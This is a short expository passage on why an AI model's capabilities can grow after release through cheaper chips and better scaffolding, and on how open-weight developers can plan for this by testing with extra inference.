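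A model can also become more dangerous after its release, even though its weights stay the same. Chips get cheaper and other people write better software for using it, so the same budget buys more attempts and each attempt may be more likely to succeed. The developer of a closed model can test it again and tighten its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate those improvements before releasing it, for example by testing it with far more inference than an ordinary user could afford at the time.
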